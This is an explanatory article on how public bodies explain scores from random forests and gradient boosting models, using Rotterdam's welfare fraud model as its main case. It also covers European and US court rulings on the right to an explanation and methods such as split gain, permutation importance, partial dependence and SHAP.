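# Explaining random forests and gradient boosting in high-stakes public decisions

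## How public bodies use tree ensembles, and why their scores need explaining

Random forests and gradient boosting are machine learning methods that predict an outcome by combining the results of many decision trees. The models they produce are called tree ensembles. Public bodies use them to rank people or cases by risk, for example to choose which benefit recipients to investigate or which reported flats to inspect first. The methods suit administrative records, which mostly come as tables with one row per person and one column per recorded fact. But nobody can follow the models' arithmetic by eye, so an official who has to justify a score tends to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output computed by a separate procedure after training. The alternative is to use a model small enough to read directly. Experts disagree about whether post-hoc explanations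 are good enough for decisions about individuals.

### From one tree to five hundred

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. Each answer sends a case down one of two branches, either to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, which holds the tree's result. To choose each question, the training procedure searches the available variables and cut-off values for the split that best separates past cases with one outcome from those with the other. It then repeats the search inside each branch.

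The Dutch register of health professionals uses a single decision tree to choose which applicants for re-registration must send in documentary evidence. The Algorithm Register's *BIG re-registration selection model*, a June 2024 entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, gives total hours worked in the past five years as an example of a question in the tree. The answers lead to either "select" or "do not select". The software offers 16 candidate trees, from four permitted depths (three to six successive questions) and four minimum group sizes per leaf (100 to 400 applications), so no applicant faces more than six questions. An official can follow the path through the tree and state the reason for the result, and the applicant can check every answer along it.

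A single tree is coarse and fragile. A few different records in the training data can change its first question and everything below it. A random forest addresses this by growing hundreds of trees and averaging their scores. The procedure grows each tree from a new random sample of the training records, drawn with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. It usually also limits each split to a small random subset of the variables. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in the average. If three trees put a person in leaves where 20, 50 and 80 percent of past cases were irregular, the forest's score is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.5.

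Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Suppose a city has twenty past cases, eight of them irregular, so the model starts everyone at a score of 0.4. The first tree splits people by whether they left a letter unanswered. Seven of the ten who did had irregular cases, compared with one of the ten who did not. The tree's two leaves therefore hold +0.3 and −0.3, which moves the scores to 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose the second tree, fitted to the remaining errors, splits people by whether they share a home, and the scores so far are on average 0.08 too low for those who do and 0.08 too high for those who do not. Someone who ignored the letter and shares a home now scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.78.

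Unlike this sketch, working models add only a small fraction of each correction, which is why they need hundreds of trees. When the outcome is a yes or a no, they also usually add up the leaf values as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no), then convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. The city of Rotterdam used a model with 500 trees on welfare recipients. *Rotterdam risk scores*, by the developer of a public interface to that model, follows a hypothetical person through one of the trees. The person had a child before the age of 17.5, has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days, has fewer than 4.5 "appointment writeups with unique results", and meets further conditions that lead to a leaf worth 0.0066. If the model converts its total in the usual way, that leaf on its own would raise a score of 0.5 to about 0.502.

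That tree is easy to read on its own, but the sum of many trees is hard to follow. One variable can appear in dozens of trees with a different cut-off in each, raising the score in some and lowering it in others depending on the other conditions in the tree. The interface can also write out, as one long sentence, the conditions that a person meets across the trees. For one run of the model, the sentence lists well over a hundred conditions, including ones on the number of outgoing emails, the number of words a social worker wrote and an age between 47.5 and 64.5, before it gives a score of 0.6661. Every condition may be correct, but the reader still can't tell which of them mattered.

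Post-hoc methods try to shorten that sentence to something usable. A local explanation covers one person's score, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a whole population. Both are separate from the model and can describe it incorrectly. The health register's tree avoids this particular risk because the model itself serves as the explanation.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

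Rotterdam, the second largest city in the Netherlands, has about 30,000 welfare recipients and investigates some of them every year. From 2017 it chose many of the people to investigate using a gradient boosting model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. Most of what the public knows about how the model works internally comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained a working copy.

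The training data consisted of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The model used 315 variables for each person: age, gender, neighbourhood, about twenty measures of language, counts of appointments and messages, and caseworkers' subjective assessments, including comments on physical appearance. Training produced 500 trees with up to nine questions each, or up to 4,500 questions in all. The model gave each recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city referred the 10 percent with the highest scores for investigation. Ten percent of the 30,000 recipients would be 3,000 people, but the city investigated only 1,000 to 1,500 a year, probably partly because it skipped people it had investigated recently. This exception is described in the model's official Algorithm Register entry,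 *Re-examining benefit recipients*.

Investigators checked some people's bank statements and proof of address. They visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an earlier article on the same system, describes thousands of high-scoring recipients under investigation since 2018 and hundreds who lost their benefits.

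The city always maintained that the model decided nothing. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the minister relayed the city's position that the algorithm estimates a risk of fraud and does not detect fraud. According to the Algorithm Register, an income consultant carried out every investigation and drew the conclusion. Both statements are right about how the process ends, but the person who receives the invitation wants to know why they were selected.

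On the city's own evaluation, the answer could not have been very convincing. Internal documents obtained by Lighthouse Reports put the model at only 50 percent better than random selection. The same documents show that random checks found some irregularity in about 21 percent of recipients. If "50 percent better" means half as many hits again, roughly 31 or 32 in every hundred people selected had something wrong with their benefit, and the other two thirds went through an investigation for nothing. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure but not by much. (A fairness assessment from the British benefits department, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), puts that department's model at around three times better than a random control group.)

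The training data partly explain the poor result. About half the people in them were labelled as irregular cases, compared with 21 percent in the random checks. Many were in the data because of anonymous tips or themed investigations (of all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, for example), so the model partly learned whom the city had suspected in the past. The data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880. Yet the city's own evaluations ranked age as the most important variable, with nearly three times the weight of the next one.

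The version of the model that the journalists ran, in use in 2020 and 2021, has age among its inputs, and the long sentence in *Rotterdam risk scores* also includes addiction problems and days with psychological struggles. Yet the Algorithm Register states that the algorithm did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, and gives nationality, age and health status as examples. The city rebuilt the model every year, so the register entry could conceivably describe another version. But Lighthouse Reports found that 70 percent of the variables were unchanged between the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 models, and a model file that includes age as an input is better evidence than a description of the model. An affected person who relied on the register would have ruled out the main driver of their score.

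The first criticism came from the city's own court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, in April 2021. Its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") found that citizens could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in an invitation. It warned that low literacy could act as a proxy, or stand-in, for a protected characteristic such as origin, and noted that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city's code contained a script to test whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it.

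The city put the model on hold in mid-2021, by the journalists' account, after similar internal assessments had found bias that it could not remove. By then it had changed the selection of variables four times. The Algorithm Register gives February 2022 as the end date. The city then explored an improved version and gave it up, having concluded that it could not rule out variables related to nationality or origin. (Amsterdam made its own attempt, the subject of Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.)

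Outsiders learned all this from what one city, Rotterdam, disclosed. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, along with the list of variables, the performance evaluations and the handbook for its data scientists. It released the trained model, the file that turns a person's data into a score, only when it faced possible court action. Rotterdam refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The city later admitted that it had accidentally left the real records, without names or postcodes, in the charts' source code. With the model and the data, the journalists could run experiments, such as scoring everyone twice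 with only the gender changed. Neither they nor anyone else checking an explanation of a score could have done that with only the code and a list of variables.

### Other systems on the public record

It is hard to establish how common tree ensembles are in government, partly because governments themselves do not know. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 Dutch public service bodies about automated risk selection and held group interviews with eleven for *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*. Some of the eleven were still working out which tools they used. Only 42 percent of the bodies answered the main questionnaire, so the findings are indicative at best.

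Amsterdam used a random forest to rank reports of illegal holiday lets, according to the Algorithm Register's *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*. The entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. The model was trained on five years of past cases. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, it estimated the risk of an illegal let, and enforcement staff took the riskiest reports first. Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam attached a post-hoc explanation to each case. It used SHAP, which gives each input a number for its share in a score, to show staff which indicators had pushed the estimate up or down. The entry describes this display as a help to the employee and mentions no version for the resident.

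The prison and probation service of England and Wales has a lower-stakes tool that automates quality checks on case notes. The official record, HMPPS's *Key Work quality assurance automation*, reports that staff tried LightGBM and XGBoost as "alternative gradient boosting libraries" without any gain, which implies that the model they kept also uses gradient boosting. Unusually, a language model first turns each note into a list of numbers, which the boosted trees take as input. An explanation that credited the score to one of those numbers could be accurate but would mean nothing to a prison officer.

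### Who needs an explanation, and for what

The prison officer's problem suggests that an explanation can only be judged for a particular reader and purpose. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) drew on more than a hundred of their own projects in this field to map these readers and purposes in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*. They identified five uses, which the last column of the table below applies to Rotterdam.

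| Use | Who needs the explanation | What it is for | In Rotterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Model builders | Finding errors, leaks and biases in what the model has learned | Age carries the most weight, with 52 people under 27 in the data |
| Trust and adoption | Policymakers, regulators, caseworkers | Judging whether the model's general reasoning is sensible | Caseworkers' remarks and language skills count towards suspicion |
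| Whether to intervene | Caseworkers | Telling reliable from unreliable scores | Most people selected had probably done nothing wrong |
| Which intervention | Caseworkers | Matching the help or action to the source of the risk | Outside the model's role: the score served only to choose whom to invite |
| Recourse | Affected people | Correcting wrong data, appealing, or changing the outcome next time | The invited recipient could not see what had counted |

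The most straightforward use of explanations is the builder's, which is to find mistakes in the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues use the running example of a system that flags police officers at risk of an adverse incident, such as unjustified use of force. Whether an incident was unjustified only becomes clear long after it happened. If that later finding gets into the training data, the model looks excellent in tests but fails in use. A global explanation that ranks this field near the top reveals the mistake. The builder can understand technical terms, but a senior police officer who has to approve the system needs factors stated in the language of the job, such as a high number of past investigations.

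A caseworker has to judge individual scores, and even a useful model can be wrong about most of the cases it selects. Suppose 5 percent of all homes contain lead hazards, compared with 30 percent of the homes a model selects. The model is six times better than random inspection, but 70 percent of the homes it selects have no hazard. In theory, an explanation helps by exposing a score that rests on something irrelevant, so that the caseworker can override it. Testing whether this works in practice requires comparing the decisions of people who have the explanation with those of people who don't. Amarasinghe and colleagues complain that developers have mostly tested their methods on benchmark problems, with research volunteers in place of real users. They also warn that the factors behind a score are not necessarily causes. An explanation may list a pupil's absences when the underlying problem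 is bullying, and a counsellor who treats the absences as the cause will choose the wrong remedy.

The map combines the affected person's need to find out whether the data or the reasoning are wrong, in order to dispute the decision, with their need to learn what to change. An explanation can meet one of these needs without meeting the other. A recipient flagged partly for a missed appointment that never happened can dispute the record. A recipient flagged for being young cannot change their age, however accurate the explanation, but may still have very good grounds for an objection.

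An independent commission concluded that Rotterdam could not explain its model to citizens in a meaningful way (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). Its members included an ombudsman, an alderman and two legal and governance scholars. The commission calls the model XGBoost, which is one software implementation of gradient boosting. In its view, an honest letter would have to tell the recipient how many of the trees had selected them for their age and how many for their living arrangements. Objecting to such a letter would be practically impossible, it argues, because the recipient would have to question the distribution of results over all the trees. Under a simple rule, by contrast, the letter could say that the recipient was selected because their age lies between A and B and they live in arrangement C.

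The contrast is fair, but it omits SHAP, the option that matters most in practice. The commission treats a count of trees as the only explanation a boosted model allows, although Amsterdam's rental inspectors were already working with SHAP. A letter based on SHAP could state how much age and housing each raised the recipient's score. This would be shorter and clearer than a tally of trees, but weaker than the plain rule, because it would not show the recipient what would have been enough to be selected or left alone.

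Auditors and courts are hard to place among the users of explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues group auditors with high-level decision-makers, who use explanations to understand the model and come to trust it. But an auditor has to find out whether the model deserves trust, and a court has to decide whether the reasons given to one person were the real reasons and whether the law accepts them. Neither can rely on an explanation alone, because the body under scrutiny produced it. They need access to the model, the data and a record of the choices that body made. Even that record was missing in Rotterdam, where Rekenkamer Rotterdam could not trace how the city had settled the ethical questions raised by its algorithm.

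## What the law requires an explanation to achieve

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is based solely on automated processing. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant explaining the person's own result or only describing the system in general. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract.

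### The phone contract and the right to an explanation

The judgment is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the proceedings, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". However, the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand the result. The agency sent nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

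CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what a proper explanation would contain. The expert said it should include the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also said the agency should supply a list of scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

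The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. It based this on the purpose of the right to an explanation. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

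This is also why handing over the algorithm is not enough. The CJEU considers neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. A city that published all 500 trees of a model like Rotterdam's would still owe the recipient an explanation. It also could not argue that the model is too complicated to explain, because the Court held that complexity does not relieve the controller (the GDPR's term for the body responsible for the processing) of its duty.

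The Court suggested that one way to comply is to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It is optional, since the Court said only that the Vienna court "could, inter alia", find such a statement sufficient.

The suggestion suits a points table, which the expert's list seems to describe. Suppose the table gives 12 points for five years or more at the same address and 4 points for less. Reaching five years adds 8 points to everybody's score, whatever else is in their file. In a tree ensemble, the same change might add a lot to one person's score and nothing to another's. A public body would have to work out the effect for each person, and a true statement about time at the address alone could hide that it only mattered in combination with something else.

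The words "actually applied" matter most for post-hoc explanations. The judges in Vienna saw clear signs that the agency had told CK something false, because the profile behind the refusal differed so much from the one she received. The CJEU held that, if so, the agency had to explain how it had arrived at the real result. The agency's explanation, "equal weighting", was about as concise and intelligible as an explanation can be, but it was false if the judges' suspicion was right.

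The Vienna court also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The CJEU did not go that far, but pointed to her separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct. If a controller objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore held that an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with EU law. In such a dispute, a judge or regulator does most of the checking. For a tree ensemble, they would need the model itself and someone able to run it.

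### When a score counts as a decision

This right applies only to automated decisions as defined in Article 22, and public bodies often deny having made one, as Rotterdam did. The German credit agency SCHUFA used much the same defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, C-634/21, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

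The CJEU required that there be a decision, that it rest solely on automated processing, and that it have legal effects on the person or affect them similarly significantly. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, provided that the third party who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant could not get the information, because the duty to provide it would fall on the bank, which does not have it, rather than on the agency.

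The body that produces the score must also comply with Article 22, which prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, even if nobody complains. The exceptions are where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A welfare office will normally need to rely on a law. According to the CJEU, that law's safeguards must include appropriate statistical procedures, measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and at least the rights to human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision.

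Using a Rotterdam-style score to choose whom to investigate probably counts as a decision. The city selected the 10 percent of people with the highest scores, which looks like drawing strongly on a score, and an investigation that includes a home visit plausibly affects someone significantly. The gap that worried the Court arose between two companies, whereas a city that runs its own model holds both the information and the power to decide, but the Court's broad definition of a decision does not depend on that gap. Still, this is an inference from a credit case, and a public body could reasonably contest it. The cut in benefits is a separate decision, which came after an investigation by a person who may have relied on the score very little.

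### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation that avoids much of this argument. *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if the decision is not solely automated. The system must be listed in Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. (Systems for critical infrastructure are listed but exempt from Article 86.) The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

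Such a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is useful where an official signs off on a score, but it gives less than the GDPR in one respect, because the article does not expressly require an account of how the model reached its output. An agency could try to comply by writing that a risk model had selected the case and that the official had then found undeclared income. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That is a campaigner's position, although a recital to the Act (an introductory statement of purpose) points the same way. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first.

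It is hard to say whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet, but on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

Two other provisions weaken that answer. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so an agency could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Taken literally, this would let a welfare office with a model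 in use today refuse an Article 86 explanation until 2030.

The European Parliament and Council's reason for the grace period supports a narrower reading. They describe it as time for providers, who would otherwise face new requirements and certification, and writing an explanation for one person requires no certificate. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the rules on high-risk systems as postponed, without distinguishing between them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte warns in *Digital Omnibus AI* against assuming a blanket extension and advises checking each obligation separately. A public body would be prudent to prepare for Article 86 requests now, and a person seeking an explanation should rely on the GDPR wherever they can.

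### Rulings on public bodies

Courts have been stricter when the state itself uses the algorithm. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, reviewed a bill that allowed administrative bodies to take some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. It upheld the bill because of its safeguards. The body must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. If secrecy prevents that description, the body may not base the decision on the algorithm alone. It must also have enough control over the processing to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them.

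The French court concluded from this last condition that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without the controller's oversight and approval. A random forest is not self-learning in this sense once training has ended, because it applies the same trees to everyone until somebody retrains it. If officials examine and approve each new version, the prohibition does not seem to apply. The duty to explain in detail and intelligibly is a more serious obstacle. It is harder to meet than the CJEU's standard, which requires a concise explanation but not an account of every step.

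An EU directive has authorities compare airline passengers' data with "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 21 June 2022), the CJEU held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of such technology might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court.

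The argument about opacity could also apply to a frozen forest, because its trees are no easier to read once they stop changing. But the ruling interprets one directive and concerns systems that modify themselves, so it is not a general ban on tree ensembles in government. The judges also allowed authorities to withhold the criteria from the passenger during the administrative procedure, provided the passenger can understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The court can then examine the criteria themselves.

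The Dutch state could have used such a compromise in its defence of SyRI, a system that linked records from tax, welfare and other bodies to flag people for possible fraud. The state kept the risk model, the algorithm and the follow-up analysis method secret, even from the judges, and told parliament that fraudsters might otherwise learn to evade detection. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that the state gave only a few example indicators, including a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year and ownership of several garages and vehicles.

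The district court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. It found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" for the court to conclude that the intrusion was necessary and proportionate. The legislation did not state which facts could justify classifying someone as a higher risk, and it did not require anyone to tell people that they had been the subject of a risk report. The judges also saw a danger that the system, which the state had used only in poor neighbourhoods, would be biased against people with low incomes or an immigrant background.

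The court treated a risk report as having a significant effect on the person, but it did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22, because the right to private life applies either way. An agency therefore might not avoid the duty of explanation by having an official make the final decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that the judgment depends on the circumstances of the case and offers little guidance on automated fraud detection in general. The court found a violation because of the combination of secrecy, broad data collection and weak safeguards, so an unexplained score is not necessarily unlawful in itself.

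In the United States, the best-known case is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, which a federal court in Texas considered in 2017. The school district used scores that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers whose scores were low. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its code secret. The judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had violated procedural due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state deprives someone of property. The parties settled, so the court never made a final ruling on whether the system was constitutional.

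The judge's main concern was that teachers could not verify their scores. A teacher could lose their job because of a typing error or a fault in the code and have no way to discover the mistake. Correcting it was also difficult, because the calculation compared teachers with one another, so changing one score could change everyone else's. Like the French court, the judge did not insist on publication. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district might then have to stop using the scores for such serious decisions. The judge still required more than the CJEU did in CK's case, where CK received a right to an account of the calculation but not to the means of repeating it.

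### How far the rulings apply to tree ensembles

None of these rulings is known to have involved a tree ensemble. CK's score apparently came from a formula with a value for each factor. The SCHUFA judgment mentions only "mathematical and statistical procedures". The type of algorithm in SyRI remained secret, although the court found no indication of deep learning. Houston's scores came from statistical models of pupils' progress, which are closer to regression than to decision trees. The French decision and the passenger case were reviews of legislation rather than of a particular model.

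The duties depend on the decision and its effects, whatever the type of model, so they cover random forests and gradient boosting. It is less clear what explanation would satisfy them. None of these courts has had to decide whether a list of SHAP values, for instance, counts as an explanation of the procedure actually applied.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanation methods from data protection law, the duties of company directors, and product safety and liability law. They found that each field of law requires different properties and that existing methods do not fully provide them. The largest gaps were in correctness (whether the explanation is true of the model) and in estimates of how confident one can be in the explanation. Their analysis predates the judgment in CK's case, which made correctness even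 more important.

### Five tests of adequacy

The courts have not issued a checklist, but their reasoning supports five questions to ask about any explanation of a score. The table separates what the law requires from what is only an interpretation of it. The GDPR duties apply where there is an automated decision under Article 22. In other cases, the questions are a standard of good practice, supported by Article 86 of the AI Act and the right to private life.

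| Test | Legal duty | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | The CJEU requires an account of the procedure and principles actually applied | Someone must test a post-hoc explanation against the model before relying on it |
| Is it stable? | No ruling states this directly | The reasons given should not change when the person's data and the model stay the same |
| Is it specific to the case? | The right covers the person's own result and which of their data the controller used | A ranking of variables for the whole population is not enough |
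| Is it understandable? | The GDPR requires a concise, intelligible form and plain language | The body should check with real recipients that they understand it |
| Is it usable to contest the decision? | The right exists so that people can give their view and contest the result | The explanation should identify a fact, a rule or a weight that the person could dispute |

Stability has the weakest legal basis. The CJEU's demand for appropriate statistical procedures concerns how a controller calculates a score, and applying it to the explanation would be a stretch. The practical argument for stability is stronger. Some explanation methods rely on random samples or on settings the analyst chooses. If a method gives age as the main reason on Monday and housing on Tuesday, for the same model and file, the recipient cannot know which to dispute, and the agency cannot credibly present either as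 the reason for its decision.

The law clearly requires an explanation to be faithful to the model, but nobody has said how much error it allows. Any explanation of a 500-tree model that fits in a letter must leave out almost everything, and this is lawful because the CJEU requires explanations to be concise. Leaving out a minor influence is different from naming the wrong main one, but it is still undecided how serious an error must be to make an explanation unlawful. The answer may depend on what the person needs to know to object to the decision.

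The tests of intelligibility and faithfulness can also conflict. Suppose an agency writes, "your age and your missed appointments raised your score." This is easy to understand, but it may be unfaithful if the appointments counted only because of the person's age. Explaining how the two factors interact makes the letter more accurate but harder to follow. The agency must still satisfy both tests, since the CJEU accepted neither an unintelligible formula nor an account that did not match the real calculation.

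## Computing feature importance and individual attributions

Before an agency can tell someone that a missed appointment raised their score, an analyst has to compute its effect. Global methods measure a variable's importance over the whole population. Local methods divide one person's score among the facts in their file, which is closer to what the GDPR requires. Both kinds depend on choices the analyst makes, often by accepting the software's default settings.

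### Importance over a whole population

The measure that takes the least computation is a by-product of training. A good split leaves the cases on either side less mixed than they were together. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, is the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. In the earlier example of twenty cases, eight of them irregular, that chance is 0.48. After the split on the unanswered letter it averages 0.30, a reduction of 0.18. A variable's split gain is the sum of these reductions over every split on that variable in every tree, with more weight given to splits that affect more cases. Boosted models usually use the reduction in training error instead of impurity.

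Split gain favours variables with many distinct values. The training procedure can cut a yes-or-no variable in only one place, but it may be able to pick the best of thousands of cuts on the number of days at the current address. Even if the number of days had nothing to do with irregularities, the best of those cuts would separate the training cases a little by chance, and the software computes gain on the same cases. If Rotterdam used split gain when it ranked age first, part of age's lead could come from the number of places a tree can cut it.

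Gain also depends on the order of a tree's splits. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small trees that predict the risk of a disease from fever and cough, with a quarter of the patients in each combination of symptoms. Tree A predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Tree B makes the same predictions but adds 10 for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in tree B. Yet the gain for cough, measured as the reduction in squared error, falls from 800 to 625, while the gain for fever rises from 400 to 800. This happens because tree B splits on cough first, so the later split on fever is credited with separating the 90s from the 10s. An auditor who compared two yearly versions of Rotterdam's model by gain could mistake an increase in the city's reliance on a variable for a decrease.

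Permutation importance largely avoids both problems. The analyst measures the model's error on cases not used in training, then shuffles one variable's values among the people in those cases and measures the error again. The increase in error is the variable's importance. The result varies from one shuffle to the next, so it is sensible to repeat the process and average the results.

Shuffling causes trouble when variables are related, because it creates more of the combinations that are uncommon in the data. Take a toy model with two yes-or-no variables, A for a missed appointment and B for a recent change of address. The model gives a score of 0.1 to everyone without A, 0.3 to people with A only, and 0.9 to people with both. The agency reviews anyone who scores 0.5 or more. Of 100 people, 40 have neither, 10 have only A, 10 have only B and 40 have both, so 20 have exactly one. After a random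 shuffle of A, about 50 do.

In real data, shuffling can create records of people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 25 years. The model will still score these records, because every record ends up in some leaf, but nothing in its training data resembled them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this as extrapolation and warn that the model's poor behaviour on such inputs can be mistaken for evidence that a variable matters.

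Shuffling can also understate importance. If an analyst shuffles only one of Rotterdam's language measures, the model's error may hardly change because the others may still carry most of the same information. Every language variable could then look unimportant on its own, even if language as a whole had a large effect on the scores. Shuffling all the language columns together, so that each person receives somebody else's complete set, would reveal that effect.

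An importance measure does not show the direction of a variable's effect. It may rank age first without showing whether the model gives higher risk scores to younger or older people. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average score changes with the variable. The analyst sets the variable to one value for everybody, keeps all other variables unchanged, and averages the model's scores. Repeating this for a range of values produces a curve.

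In the toy model, the average score is 0.20 if nobody has moved recently and 0.50 if everybody has. The plot shows this average increase of 0.30, but none of the 100 people's scores would rise by that amount. A recent move adds 0.60 for the 50 people with a missed appointment and nothing for the other 50, whose score is 0.1 either way. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018) recommends adding separate lines for individual people to the same plot, which is called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. If these lines diverge from the average, the variable probably interacts with another one.

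The same guide suggests placing a histogram of the variable beside the curve to show where the model had little training data. For Rotterdam, it would have shown how few young people were in the training data. Neither addition prevents unrealistic inputs, since setting everyone's age to 19 still produces 19-year-olds with 25 years at one address.

### SHAP values

SHAP values (the name stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations) divide the gap between one person's score and an average score among the variables. They follow a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out what a group of players earns together. Imagine starting with an empty file and revealing the person's facts one at a time. Each fact gets credit for the change in the expected score when it appears. Because that change depends on which facts are already on the table, the rule averages it over all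 possible orders. The SHAP value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every set S of variables that does not include i. The term v(S) is the expected score when only the variables in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected score when i also becomes known. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all M! orderings of the variables in which those in S come first, in any order, and i comes immediately after them.

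Lundberg and colleagues argue for SHAP because they say it is the only additive method with three properties. The attributions add up exactly to the gap between the person's score and the average. A missing variable gets zero. If the model is changed so that a variable has a larger effect, that variable's attribution never falls. Split gain lacks this last property, which they call consistency, but SHAP satisfies it. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP gives fever and cough 30 each in tree A, and gives cough 35 and fever 30 in tree B.

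They also asked 34 online workers to divide the rise in risk in tree A, from an average of 20 to the patient's 80, between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split. This is modest support, because the participants could see the whole tree, which had only two variables.

The proof that SHAP is unique takes v as given, but there are several reasonable ways to define v, the expected score when some facts are unknown. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider a SHAP value underdetermined unless the analyst states which definition they used. The simplest method is to fill in the unknown facts from background data, which are records of other people, without regard to the known facts. Researchers call the resulting values interventional SHAP values.

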